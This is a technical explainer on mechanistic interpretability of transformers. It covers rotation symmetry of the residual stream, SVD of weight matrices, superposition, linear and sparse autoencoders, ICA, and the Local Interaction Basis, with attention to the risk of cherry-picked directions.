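# Linear autoencoders and weight-based methods for separating a transformer's computation, and the problem of cherry-picked explanations

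## Why a transformer's computation has no ready-made parts

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes those lists through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes those scores by examining its internals, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. This requires parts that are small enough to understand alone and that together add up to what the network does. A compiled program is already divided into instructions, but the numbers inside a transformer mostly have no such division, so researchers have to supply one.

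Linear methods divide a transformer's computation into parts by choosing directions in the space of activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on a given text. Linear autoencoders, changes of basis and singular vectors choose these directions in different ways. These methods are appealing because anyone can write out a linear map and follow it by hand. But they yield a great many directions, and a researcher who presents a handful of good-looking ones has not yet shown much about the rest.

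### The residual stream, the heads and the MLP layers

For each token the model keeps one vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it, and no layer overwrites it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of small transformers on this fact, which makes the final state a plain sum:

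$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum_{h} a^{h} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^0$ is the token's embedding (its starting vector), $a^h$ is what attention head $h$ adds, and $m^\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds. Multiplying $x^{\text{final}}$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the scores for the next token.

An attention head moves information between tokens. Leaving out position information and a constant scale, its output at token $i$ is

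$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, therefore sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what it copies from there. Software stores the four factors separately because that is much faster. The products are better for analysis because the factors are not unique. For any invertible matrix $S$, replacing $W_O$ with $W_O S^{-1}$ and $W_V$ with $S W_V$ gives the same $W_{OV}$. The products are also simpler than their size suggests, because a head usually works in only 64 or 128 dimensions. Its OV matrix is $d$ by $d$ but responds to at most that many independent directions and sends everything else to zero.

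The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately:

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $W_{\text{in}} x$ separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $W_{\text{in}} x$ is a neuron, and a typical layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their models and called their lack of progress in understanding MLPs a major weakness.

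### The freedom to rotate

The heads, layers and neurons are parts of a sort. The trouble lies in the vector that connects them. Take any orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so that $R^{\top}R = I$. Replace every residual vector $x$ by $Rx$. To compensate, multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and each matrix that reads from it by $R^{\top}$ on the right. An MLP layer then computes

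$$R\,W_{\text{out}}\;\sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top} R x\right) = R\,W_{\text{out}}\;\sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}x\right) = R\,m(x)$$

The MLP's neurons take the same values as before, and its output is the old output, rotated. For a head, $W_{OV}$ becomes $R W_{OV} R^{\top}$ and $W_{QK}$ becomes $R W_{QK} R^{\top}$, so the attention scores stay the same and the output is rotated. Adding rotated vectors gives a rotated sum, so the residual stream stays rotated through every layer until the unembedding, now $W_U R^{\top}$, undoes the rotation. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the 17th coordinates of their residual streams need not correspond. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

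The product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ of a later layer's input matrix with an earlier layer's output matrix is among the quantities that the rotation leaves unchanged, because $R^{\top}R$ cancels in the middle. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. For pairs of heads, composition scores reduce each product to a single number.

Normalisation restricts this freedom, because real transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer uses it. Without that step, any invertible matrix $S$ could replace $R$, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes. The simplest normalisation, RMSNorm, divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size. A stretch $S$ changes that size by a factor $\|Sx\|/\|x\|$, which differs from token to token, so no fixed change to the weights can compensate for it. Rotations are still allowed because they preserve length. *SliceGPT*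 (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) stated this as a theorem and used it to compress models. The method rotates the activations so that most of their variation falls on a few coordinates, then deletes the least important ones. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot task performance.

Many models multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising. This operation depends on the choice of axes, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that it does not commute with a rotation unless all the gains are equal. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. But one can multiply the gains into the matrices that read the stream, and the subtraction into the matrices that write to it. This leaves only RMSNorm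 without gains, so any rotation is possible again.

MLP neurons are different, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons hold the values $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, $(1, -1)$ becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, and no adjustment to the surrounding weights can fix this for all inputs. We can still reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, scale each by a positive factor, but mixing them changes the function. So it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but this argument gives no reason to expect an answer to the same question about a residual coordinate.

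### Axes in trained models

Trained transformers concentrate extreme values on a few coordinates, even though the algebra does not single out any axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. If the axes were arbitrary, a large signal should spread thinly over all of them. To check the algebra, the researchers trained a variant with a normalisation unaffected by rotation, then rotated its weights at random. The loss changed by less than it varied between training runs, so the model's function did not depend on the axes.

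They suspected Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models, because it keeps a separate running record of the gradient for each weight and so treats the stored coordinates as special. They did not claim to have proved this. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested it with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which is 3 for a bell curve. Kurtosis reached about 140 in GPT-2-style models trained with Adam but stayed near 3 in those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD models were also worse language models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The more convincing evidence is that an Adam variant that keeps its records in a rotated basis removed the outliers without loss of performance. A small replication, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found the same contrast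 between Adam and SGD at 12 million parameters.

The outlier coordinates can still be useful to the trained model. Kaul and colleagues suspected that they correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, but *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that they generally serve to predict common words. Both could be partly right, because the optimiser may explain why a signal lands on a coordinate axis while the model still uses that signal.

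Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* goes much further and argues that the standard coordinates are already a good set of parts. The method records which coordinates tend to be positive and which negative for words in one category, such as animals, then scores other words by how many signs match. Across 175 categories and four language models, the average detection score was 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This is a striking result for a method with no training, but it does not establish that the standard axes are special. If animal words share a shift in a direction that isn't aligned with any one axis, a random rotation would also spread that shift over many coordinates. Each sign would be only slightly biased, but a count over hundreds of signs could still detect the shift. Testing whether the standard axes are special therefore requires comparing these scores with those from the same count in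 a randomly rotated basis.

The algebra covers only exact copies of one network, so it can't be used to predict how models trained separately on the same task will be related. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between such models. The smaller experiment used two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained from different random starts to check nested brackets. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds its input from a long list of candidate directions with only a few active at a time, on one model's activations. When applied to another model's activations, it did worse than always guessing the mean, with explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for guessing the mean. After McCann fitted the single rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations,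 explained variance rose to 0.965–0.987. The same procedure gave 0.85 to 0.99 between nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

The jump is less informative than it looks. In a companion experiment, where the models shared their input and output weights, McCann fed the autoencoder random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the noise alone scored 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only aligns the overall shape of two sets of activations could therefore produce most of the recovered score without matching any features. Feature-level tests gave weaker results. In the same shared-weight models, the correlation between an autoencoder feature's firing in one model and in another rose from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74 after rotation, compared with 0.96 or more within one model, and the weights never came close to aligning. McCann also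 claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, based on their distance from the identity and the distribution of their eigenvalues. Neither measure determines which directions map to which, and McCann's summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists this claim among those most in need of scrutiny.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides some further support. It describes rotations fitted between language models trained separately on different languages. At the best layer for English and French, the nearest neighbour of a rotated vector was the correct counterpart 98.1% of the time. Retrieval is a harder test to pass by accident, since noise with the right covariance has no correct counterpart to find. Together, the two studies make it plausible that separately trained models arrive at similar geometry in different coordinates,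 though they do not show that the models are exact rotated copies of one another.

### The singular value decomposition

If coordinates are a poor guide to the residual stream, one remedy is to let a weight matrix pick the directions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k$$

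Each part measures how much of $x$ lies along a read direction $v_k$, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_k \ge 0$, and writes it along a write direction $u_k$. The read directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the write directions. By convention, the largest $\sigma_k$ comes first.

A two-by-two case takes a few lines by hand. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

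The read directions are the eigenvectors of $W^{\top}W$, the vectors that it stretches without turning. Multiplying it into $(1, 1)$ gives $(45, 45)$, and into $(1, -1)$ gives $(5, -5)$. So $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with singular values $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Applying $W$ to each read direction and dividing by its singular value gives the write directions, $u_1 = (1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2 = (3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. Multiplied out, the two parts are

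$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. This is hard to see from the original four entries. The first also accounts for 45/50, or 90%, of the matrix's squared size.

The SVD handles the rotation freedom well. Rotating the residual stream by $R$ turns an OV matrix with parts $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ into one with parts $\sigma_k (Ru_k)(Rv_k)^{\top}$. The singular values stay the same and the singular vectors rotate with the residual stream, so the analysis finds the same directions in either version of the network. But multiplying learned gains into a matrix changes its singular vectors, so two analysts who treat the gains differently will get different answers from the same model. The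 SVD also returns perpendicular directions whether or not the model's own features are perpendicular.

### Features and superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as a word being plural or the text being in French. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction $w_i$ in activation space and that the activation is a sum $\sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) adopt this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

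Neurons are an obvious place to look for features because they have privileged axes. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their unit directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU after each reading sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the correct signal. When two features are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and Elhage and colleagues found that it appeared in small networks as they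 made the training features sparser. It can occur in the residual stream as well as among neurons, and it limits linear methods. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a change of basis gives exactly $d$ directions and the SVD of a square matrix gives at most $d$, so neither can give every feature its own direction when there are more than $d$ features.

The analyst still has to choose a source of directions. One option is to run the model on text and find the directions that best reconstruct its activations, as a linear autoencoder does. Another is to use the interactions between layers, looking for axes along which each direction in one layer affects only a few in the next. A third is to ignore text and take singular vectors from the weights. The results depend on the texts chosen in the first case, the layers and measure of influence in the second, and the matrices in the third. Each method also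 produces far more directions than a paper can reasonably show. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head has 9,216 singular directions on the write side of its OV matrices alone. A paper that displays ten of them could be showing typical examples or, through cherry-picking, the best ten.

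## What a linear autoencoder can and cannot separate

A linear autoencoder learns its directions from a model's saved activations, using two matrices. The encoder $E$ turns each activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, into $k$ numbers known as latents, and the decoder $D$ turns the latents back into $d$ numbers. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared error over all the saved activations:

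$$L(E, D) = \sum_x \|x - DEx\|^2$$

Each latent has a row of $E$, the direction it reads, and a column of $D$, the direction it writes. These directions usually aren't the model's features, and more data or longer training won't fix this, because many different sets of directions give exactly the same loss.

### The loss fixes a subspace

Suppose the activations have mean zero, which we can arrange by subtracting their average. For any decoder $D$ with linearly independent columns, the best encoder is $E = (D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}$. Then $DE$ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the decoder's columns. The error is the part of the activations outside that subspace, so we only need to choose the subspace that minimizes it.

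Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the best $k$-dimensional subspace, which is spanned by the $k$ eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are called principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The average error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) also proved that the error has no local minima worse than the global minimum. At every other stationary point, some small change to the weights lowers the error.

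But the optimum leaves the individual directions open. Take any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $A$, and replace $E$ with $AE$ and $D$ with $DA^{-1}$. Then

$$(DA^{-1})(AE)\,x = DE\,x$$

Replacing the encoder $E$ with $AE$ and the decoder $D$ with $DA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every reconstruction and the loss unchanged, even though each new latent is a linear combination of the old ones. Two training runs on the same activations from different starting weights can therefore produce different latents that are equally good. This freedom goes beyond rotating the residual stream, since $A$ can also stretch and skew. The problem is worst when the number of latents $k$ equals the activation dimension $d$, because any invertible $E$, even a random one, gives zero error when paired with its inverse.

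### Two features that overlap

A small example shows what happens to the features. Let each activation be $x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent with variance 1. The covariance matrix is

$$w_1 w_1^{\top} + w_2 w_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues add up to the trace, 2, and multiply to the determinant, 0.64, so they are 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvectors point along $w_1 + w_2 = (1.6, 0.8)$ and $w_1 - w_2 = (0.4, -0.8)$. If we scale them to unit length and project the activation onto them, we get

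$$p_1 = \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{5}}(f_1 + f_2), \qquad p_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{5}}(f_1 - f_2)$$

One component measures the sum of the features and the other their difference. An autoencoder with a single latent keeps the sum, which carries 80% of the variance. It reconstructs $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the same point, $(0.8, 0.4)$, so we can't tell from its output which feature was active.

With two latents, a linear encoder can separate the features perfectly. The rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ return exactly $f_1$ and $f_2$. The first row differs from $w_1$ because it must be perpendicular to $w_2$ to keep $f_2$ from affecting its output. But every invertible encoder has zero reconstruction error, so the error does not single this one out. PCA recovers individual features only when they are perpendicular and their variances differ. Here the variances are equal, so PCA would not help even if the features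 were perpendicular, because every pair of perpendicular axes would be principal.

### Extra criteria for choosing directions

Weight decay penalises large weights by adding $\lambda(\|E\|^2 + \|D\|^2)$ to the loss, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. This rules out stretching the latents freely. Making a latent ten times larger multiplies its row of $E$ by ten and divides its column of $D$ by ten, and the penalty is lowest when the row and column have equal norms. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that $E = D^{\top}$ at every stationary point and that only rotations and reflections of the latents remain free. An SVD of the decoder then yields the principal directions. They began this work after an earlier paper reported recovering those directions from a trained linear autoencoder. The freedom to choose $A$ should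 have prevented this, but the code had used weight decay, which explained the result.

The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. Along a principal direction whose total squared activation is $\sigma_i^2$, the autoencoder returns a fraction $1 - \lambda/\sigma_i^2$ of the input, or zero if $\sigma_i^2$ is below $\lambda$. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that giving each latent a different penalty strength removes the remaining rotations and leaves only the sign of each latent undetermined. In the two-feature example, however, the autoencoder then reliably finds the sum and the difference of the features rather than the features themselves.

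A sparsity penalty can do better. Suppose the decoder's columns have unit length and the penalty is the total size of the latents, $\sum_i |z_i|$. When $f_1$ alone is active with strength 1, the penalty is 1 if the latents are the features and $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$ if they are the principal axes. No set of unit directions can give a penalty below 1 here, because $x$ has length 1. But when both features are active with strength 1, the penalty is 2 for the features and only 1.79 for the principal axes. The penalty therefore favors the features when they seldom occur together, but can favor the wrong directions when they usually do.

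Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the features are independent and don't follow a bell curve. It first whitens the data by rescaling each principal component to variance 1. In the example this gives $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are the two features rotated by 45 degrees, up to a sign. Rotating whitened data doesn't change its covariance, so ICA uses the shape of the distribution to choose a rotation. Sums of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the rotation that makes the latents look least like one.

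Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus the bell curve's value of 3, shows how this works. If both features have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the mixture $f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta$ has

$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

The excess kurtosis of a projection equals $\kappa$ along either feature and $\kappa/2$ halfway between them. A feature that is active 1% of the time, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 47.5 for the whitened principal components. For Gaussian features the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so ICA cannot identify their directions.

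These criteria can pick better directions, but a linear encoder still can't separate more features than there are dimensions. In the earlier case of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the directions add up to zero. If we apply one linear reading to all three, the results must also add up to zero, so no reading can return 1 for one feature and 0 for the other two.

### What a ReLU changes in a toy network

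In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained two small networks that squeeze $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then try to recover them. The networks differ only in the last step:

$$x' = W^{\top}W x + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

Here the input $x$ is the list of true feature strengths, and column $W_i$ is the network's direction for feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss weights each feature's squared error by an importance $I_i$. The main comparison used 20 features in 5 dimensions, with importance falling as $0.7^i$. A larger version used 80 features in 20 dimensions, with importance falling as $0.9^i$.

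The linear network learned the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. Once the features were sparse enough for superposition, the ReLU network first overlapped the less important ones in opposite pairs, with $W_j = -W_i$. At higher sparsity it used other arrangements. The larger networks behaved similarly.

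For uncorrelated features of equal variance, and with the bias taking care of the averages, we can write the linear network's loss, up to a constant factor, as

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_i\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Sparsity changes the variance of the features, which scales the whole expression but doesn't change which $W$ is best. For two equally important features in one dimension, the sums total 1 if the network drops one feature. They total 2 if it stores both as an opposite pair, $W = (1, -1)$, because each feature appears with the wrong sign in the other's output.

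A ReLU removes that negative signal, so the opposite pair fails only when both features are active, whereas dropping a feature causes an error whenever it is active. If each feature is active with a small probability $p$, the opposite pair fails with probability $p^2$, and dropping a feature causes an error with probability $p$. Elhage and colleagues tested this two-feature case with features active between 100% and 1% of the time, and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly as sparsity and importance vary.

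The linear network in this experiment could line up with individual features because the loss scored each feature separately on known axes. This may make linear methods look better than they are, since someone studying a language model has only the compressed vector $Wx$ and doesn't know the features. The toy networks are better evidence about what the language model may be doing. If the model relies on a nonlinearity to keep overlapping features apart, a purely linear method cannot undo the overlap.

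### Compressing a program with one linear map

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, tried linear compression on transformers whose features they knew in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others. They then forced the model to work in a smaller space through a single matrix $C$. When a layer writes a vector $y$, the smaller stream receives $Cy$, and when a layer reads the stream's contents $h$, it receives $C^{\top}h$. They froze the compiled weights and trained only $C$, using the loss

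$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{loss}\left(f(x), \hat{f}_C(x)\right) + \sum_i \left\|h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{C,i}(x)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $f$ and $\hat{f}_C$ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_{C,i}$ are the outputs of their $i$-th layers. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder's loss, this one also measures how compression changes the model's final output.

One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its compiled model uses 14 dimensions, but 6 were enough for essentially the same performance. Lindner and colleagues examined an 8-dimensional version through $C^{\top}C$, which shows how much each pair of original variables overlaps after compression. The input marker for x, the intermediate variable recording whether a token is x, and the final fraction mostly had their own dimensions, though the first two shared some space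 because they carry nearly the same information. The compression dropped the markers for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need. It kept the position markers in overlapping directions, as in the toy networks, since only one of them is active at each token. Keeping the top 8 principal components did not separate needed from unneeded variables like this, because variance alone doesn't show what a later layer will use.

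The other program sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compressed model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they point the same way). Most of the difference came from the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled model gives every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a number along one dimension. So even with every other weight frozen, a linear map trained partly to match the layers led to a different encoding. Checking only the accuracy would not have revealed this. Lindner and colleagues could find it because they had the original program to compare against, and nobody has such a program for a language model.

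### Linear maps on language models

Training a plain linear autoencoder on a language model's activations has little benefit, because PCA gives the same subspace without training. SliceGPT effectively uses a linear encoder and decoder of this kind, but to save computation. In interpretability, PCA serves mostly as a baseline for other methods, such as the Local Interaction Basis, which chooses axes by how layers affect one another.

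The fullest test of linear directions is *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which fitted independent component analysis (ICA) to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer. Each fit gives one matrix that computes component scores from an activation and another that maps the scores back. On raw GPT-2 activations, the fit passed the standard convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length raised this to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10. The division is not linear and discards the activation's length, so the method is linear only after that step.

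Liu and Han then drew 50 converged components at random from each model and asked experts to label them. The experts gave 142 of the 150 components a usable label, and 127 a high-confidence one. A second expert wrote new prompts that should or should not activate each of the 127, and judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.16 on a similarly structured sentence about leaving before dinner. Random sampling makes these figures much more informative than hand-picked examples. But the experts labelled only ICA components, so we don't know how many principal components or random directions would have passed the same test. The second expert also saw the original label before testing it, and could revise it.

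Labels are also easiest to find for the simplest components. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component depends on by cutting the context to the last few tokens and checking whether the component still ranked among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Since ICA looks for distributions far from a bell curve, it may find detectors of words and short phrases more readily than directions that depend on a whole passage. Of the audited components, 87 had labels of the word or phrase type.

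On a standard benchmark, classifiers given only a few ICA components did about as well as those given features from public sparse autoencoders, and better than those given principal components. Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative part, which amounts to applying a ReLU in each direction, so this comparison was not purely linear either. They also report that editing along a small or medium number of ICA components affected chosen concepts more selectively than editing public sparse autoencoder features.

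### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gets around the limit on the number of directions with a nonlinear encoder. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on two small Pythia models is

$$c = \operatorname{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

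The matrix $M$ can have more rows than $x$ has entries, and $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' absolute values. For the three features at 120 degrees, the ReLU isolates whichever one is active, which no linear encoder can do. The decoder is still linear, so each feature still has one direction.

Cunningham and colleagues compared methods by having a language model describe each direction from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict the direction's activation on other texts. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. With 150 features per method, sparse autoencoders clearly beat PCA, ICA, random directions and the standard coordinates in early layers. Their lead shrank with depth, though. ICA was comparable by layer 4, and the improvement was minimal in the final layer. Liu and Han object that this ICA baseline used an unoptimised,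 off-the-shelf implementation, which is a reasonable complaint given their own convergence problems. These scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because autoencoders fitted to untrained models can score well too.

Another experiment in the same paper helps separate the effect of the ReLU from that of the sparsity penalty. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences in which it had to name the person receiving something, and replaced the strengths of a few features with their values from a sentence about someone else. They counted how many replacements it took to make the model's output match its output for the other sentence. Sparse autoencoders needed fewer replacements than PCA, but an autoencoder with a ReLU and no sparsity penalty did not. Stronger penalties also gave worse reconstructions and left a larger gap to the target output even after many replacements.

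In the three years since those results, sparse autoencoders have become the standard tool for finding features. Newer ones often use other nonlinearities. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the Gemma Scope collection uses JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero, and Llama Scope uses TopK, which keeps only the largest few values. Training sparse autoencoders at scale takes a lot of computation and storage. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope's hundreds of autoencoders required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. *ReSAE* (2026) argues that training a separate autoencoder for each layer wastes capacity, since a linear map with an offset can already predict much of a later layer's activations from an earlier one's.

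Liu and Han therefore propose ICA as a first analysis that takes little compute, to be run before training a sparse autoencoder. ICA recovered many directions close to those of public sparse autoencoders, along with others that no single autoencoder feature captured well. Its components often responded to several related words, while the autoencoder features more often responded to particular tokens.

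## Choosing a basis in which layers interact sparsely

PCA, ICA and ordinary sparse autoencoders choose their directions from the activations of a single layer. They ignore what the next layer does with those activations, so some of those directions can capture variation that the model never uses. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) takes into account both the activations and how the next layer uses them. It is a change of basis for every layer, designed so that each direction affects only a few directions in the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The Local Interaction Basis*. It had some success on two toy tasks and almost none on two small language models.

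LIB gives a layer at most as many directions as it has dimensions, so it cannot handle superposition. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the work, explained in a summary that it wanted to start with the simplest version of its theory and to try a different approach from the rest of the field.

### Weights that make no difference

The theory comes from a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which calls a network degenerate when many different settings of its weights compute the same function. A familiar example is the freedom to choose the factors of the OV matrix, which comes with the architecture and which researchers know how to remove. Training can add more freedom that depends on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this data-dependent freedom clutters a network with weights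 that have no effect, and they want a description that is the same for every equivalent setting.

They identify three sources of this freedom. The first is linear dependence between neurons in a layer. If the third neuron equals the sum of the first two on every training input, the next layer can read either the third neuron or the other two and give the same output. Each such relation frees one weight for every neuron in the next layer. The second source is a direction that no later layer responds to, since the weights that write to it can take almost any value. The third is a pair of ReLU neurons that switch on and off together on every training input. One can mix them with positive coefficients and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights. Mixing neurons normally changes the function, and this exception holds only on the training data.

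Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant parameters, is the reason to expect such freedom in trained networks. It predicts that training favours more degenerate solutions and that these generalise better. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss, and they had to modify the theory before using it on real networks.

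They also prove that one can choose a representation of a ReLU network with at least one non-interacting pair of directions in neighbouring layers for each parameter freed by dependent activations or synchronised neurons. This representation is awkward to build when the relations are only approximate, so they propose another basis for practical use. It removes dependence in the activations and in the gradients but does not handle synchronised neurons. The proof therefore doesn't cover it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it makes interactions sparse in a nonlinear network.

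The derivation of the practical basis starts from how much the network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. It assumes that a layer's activations are independent of the gradients passed back to it, and that each layer can be treated separately. The paper calls these assumptions strong. Under them, only two matrices matter in each layer, one holding the average products of activations and the other the average products of gradients. A basis in which both are diagonal shows which directions carry no variation and which have no effect.

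### Building the basis

LIB is a local version of this idea that uses gradients to the next layer instead of to the final output. It starts at the output, where the basis is the principal components of the outputs, and works backwards. It computes the basis for each earlier layer as follows.

1. Subtract the mean from the activations $f$, drop any principal component with almost no variance, and whiten the rest, as ICA does. Call the result $\tilde f$.
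2. For every input $x$, compute the Jacobian $J(x)$. Its entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which LIB direction $i$ in the next layer changes with whitened direction $j$ in this one.
3. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and take its SVD. Rotate $\tilde f$ to the read directions.
4. Drop the directions whose singular values are almost zero, because the next layer does not respond to them. Multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that directions with more effect get larger numbers.

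The read directions are the eigenvectors of the average

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)$$

and the whole transformation is a single linear map applied to the centred activations:

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\,(f - \bar f)$$

The rows of $U$ are the principal directions, and $D$ holds their variances. The rows of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $M$, and $\Lambda$ holds their eigenvalues.

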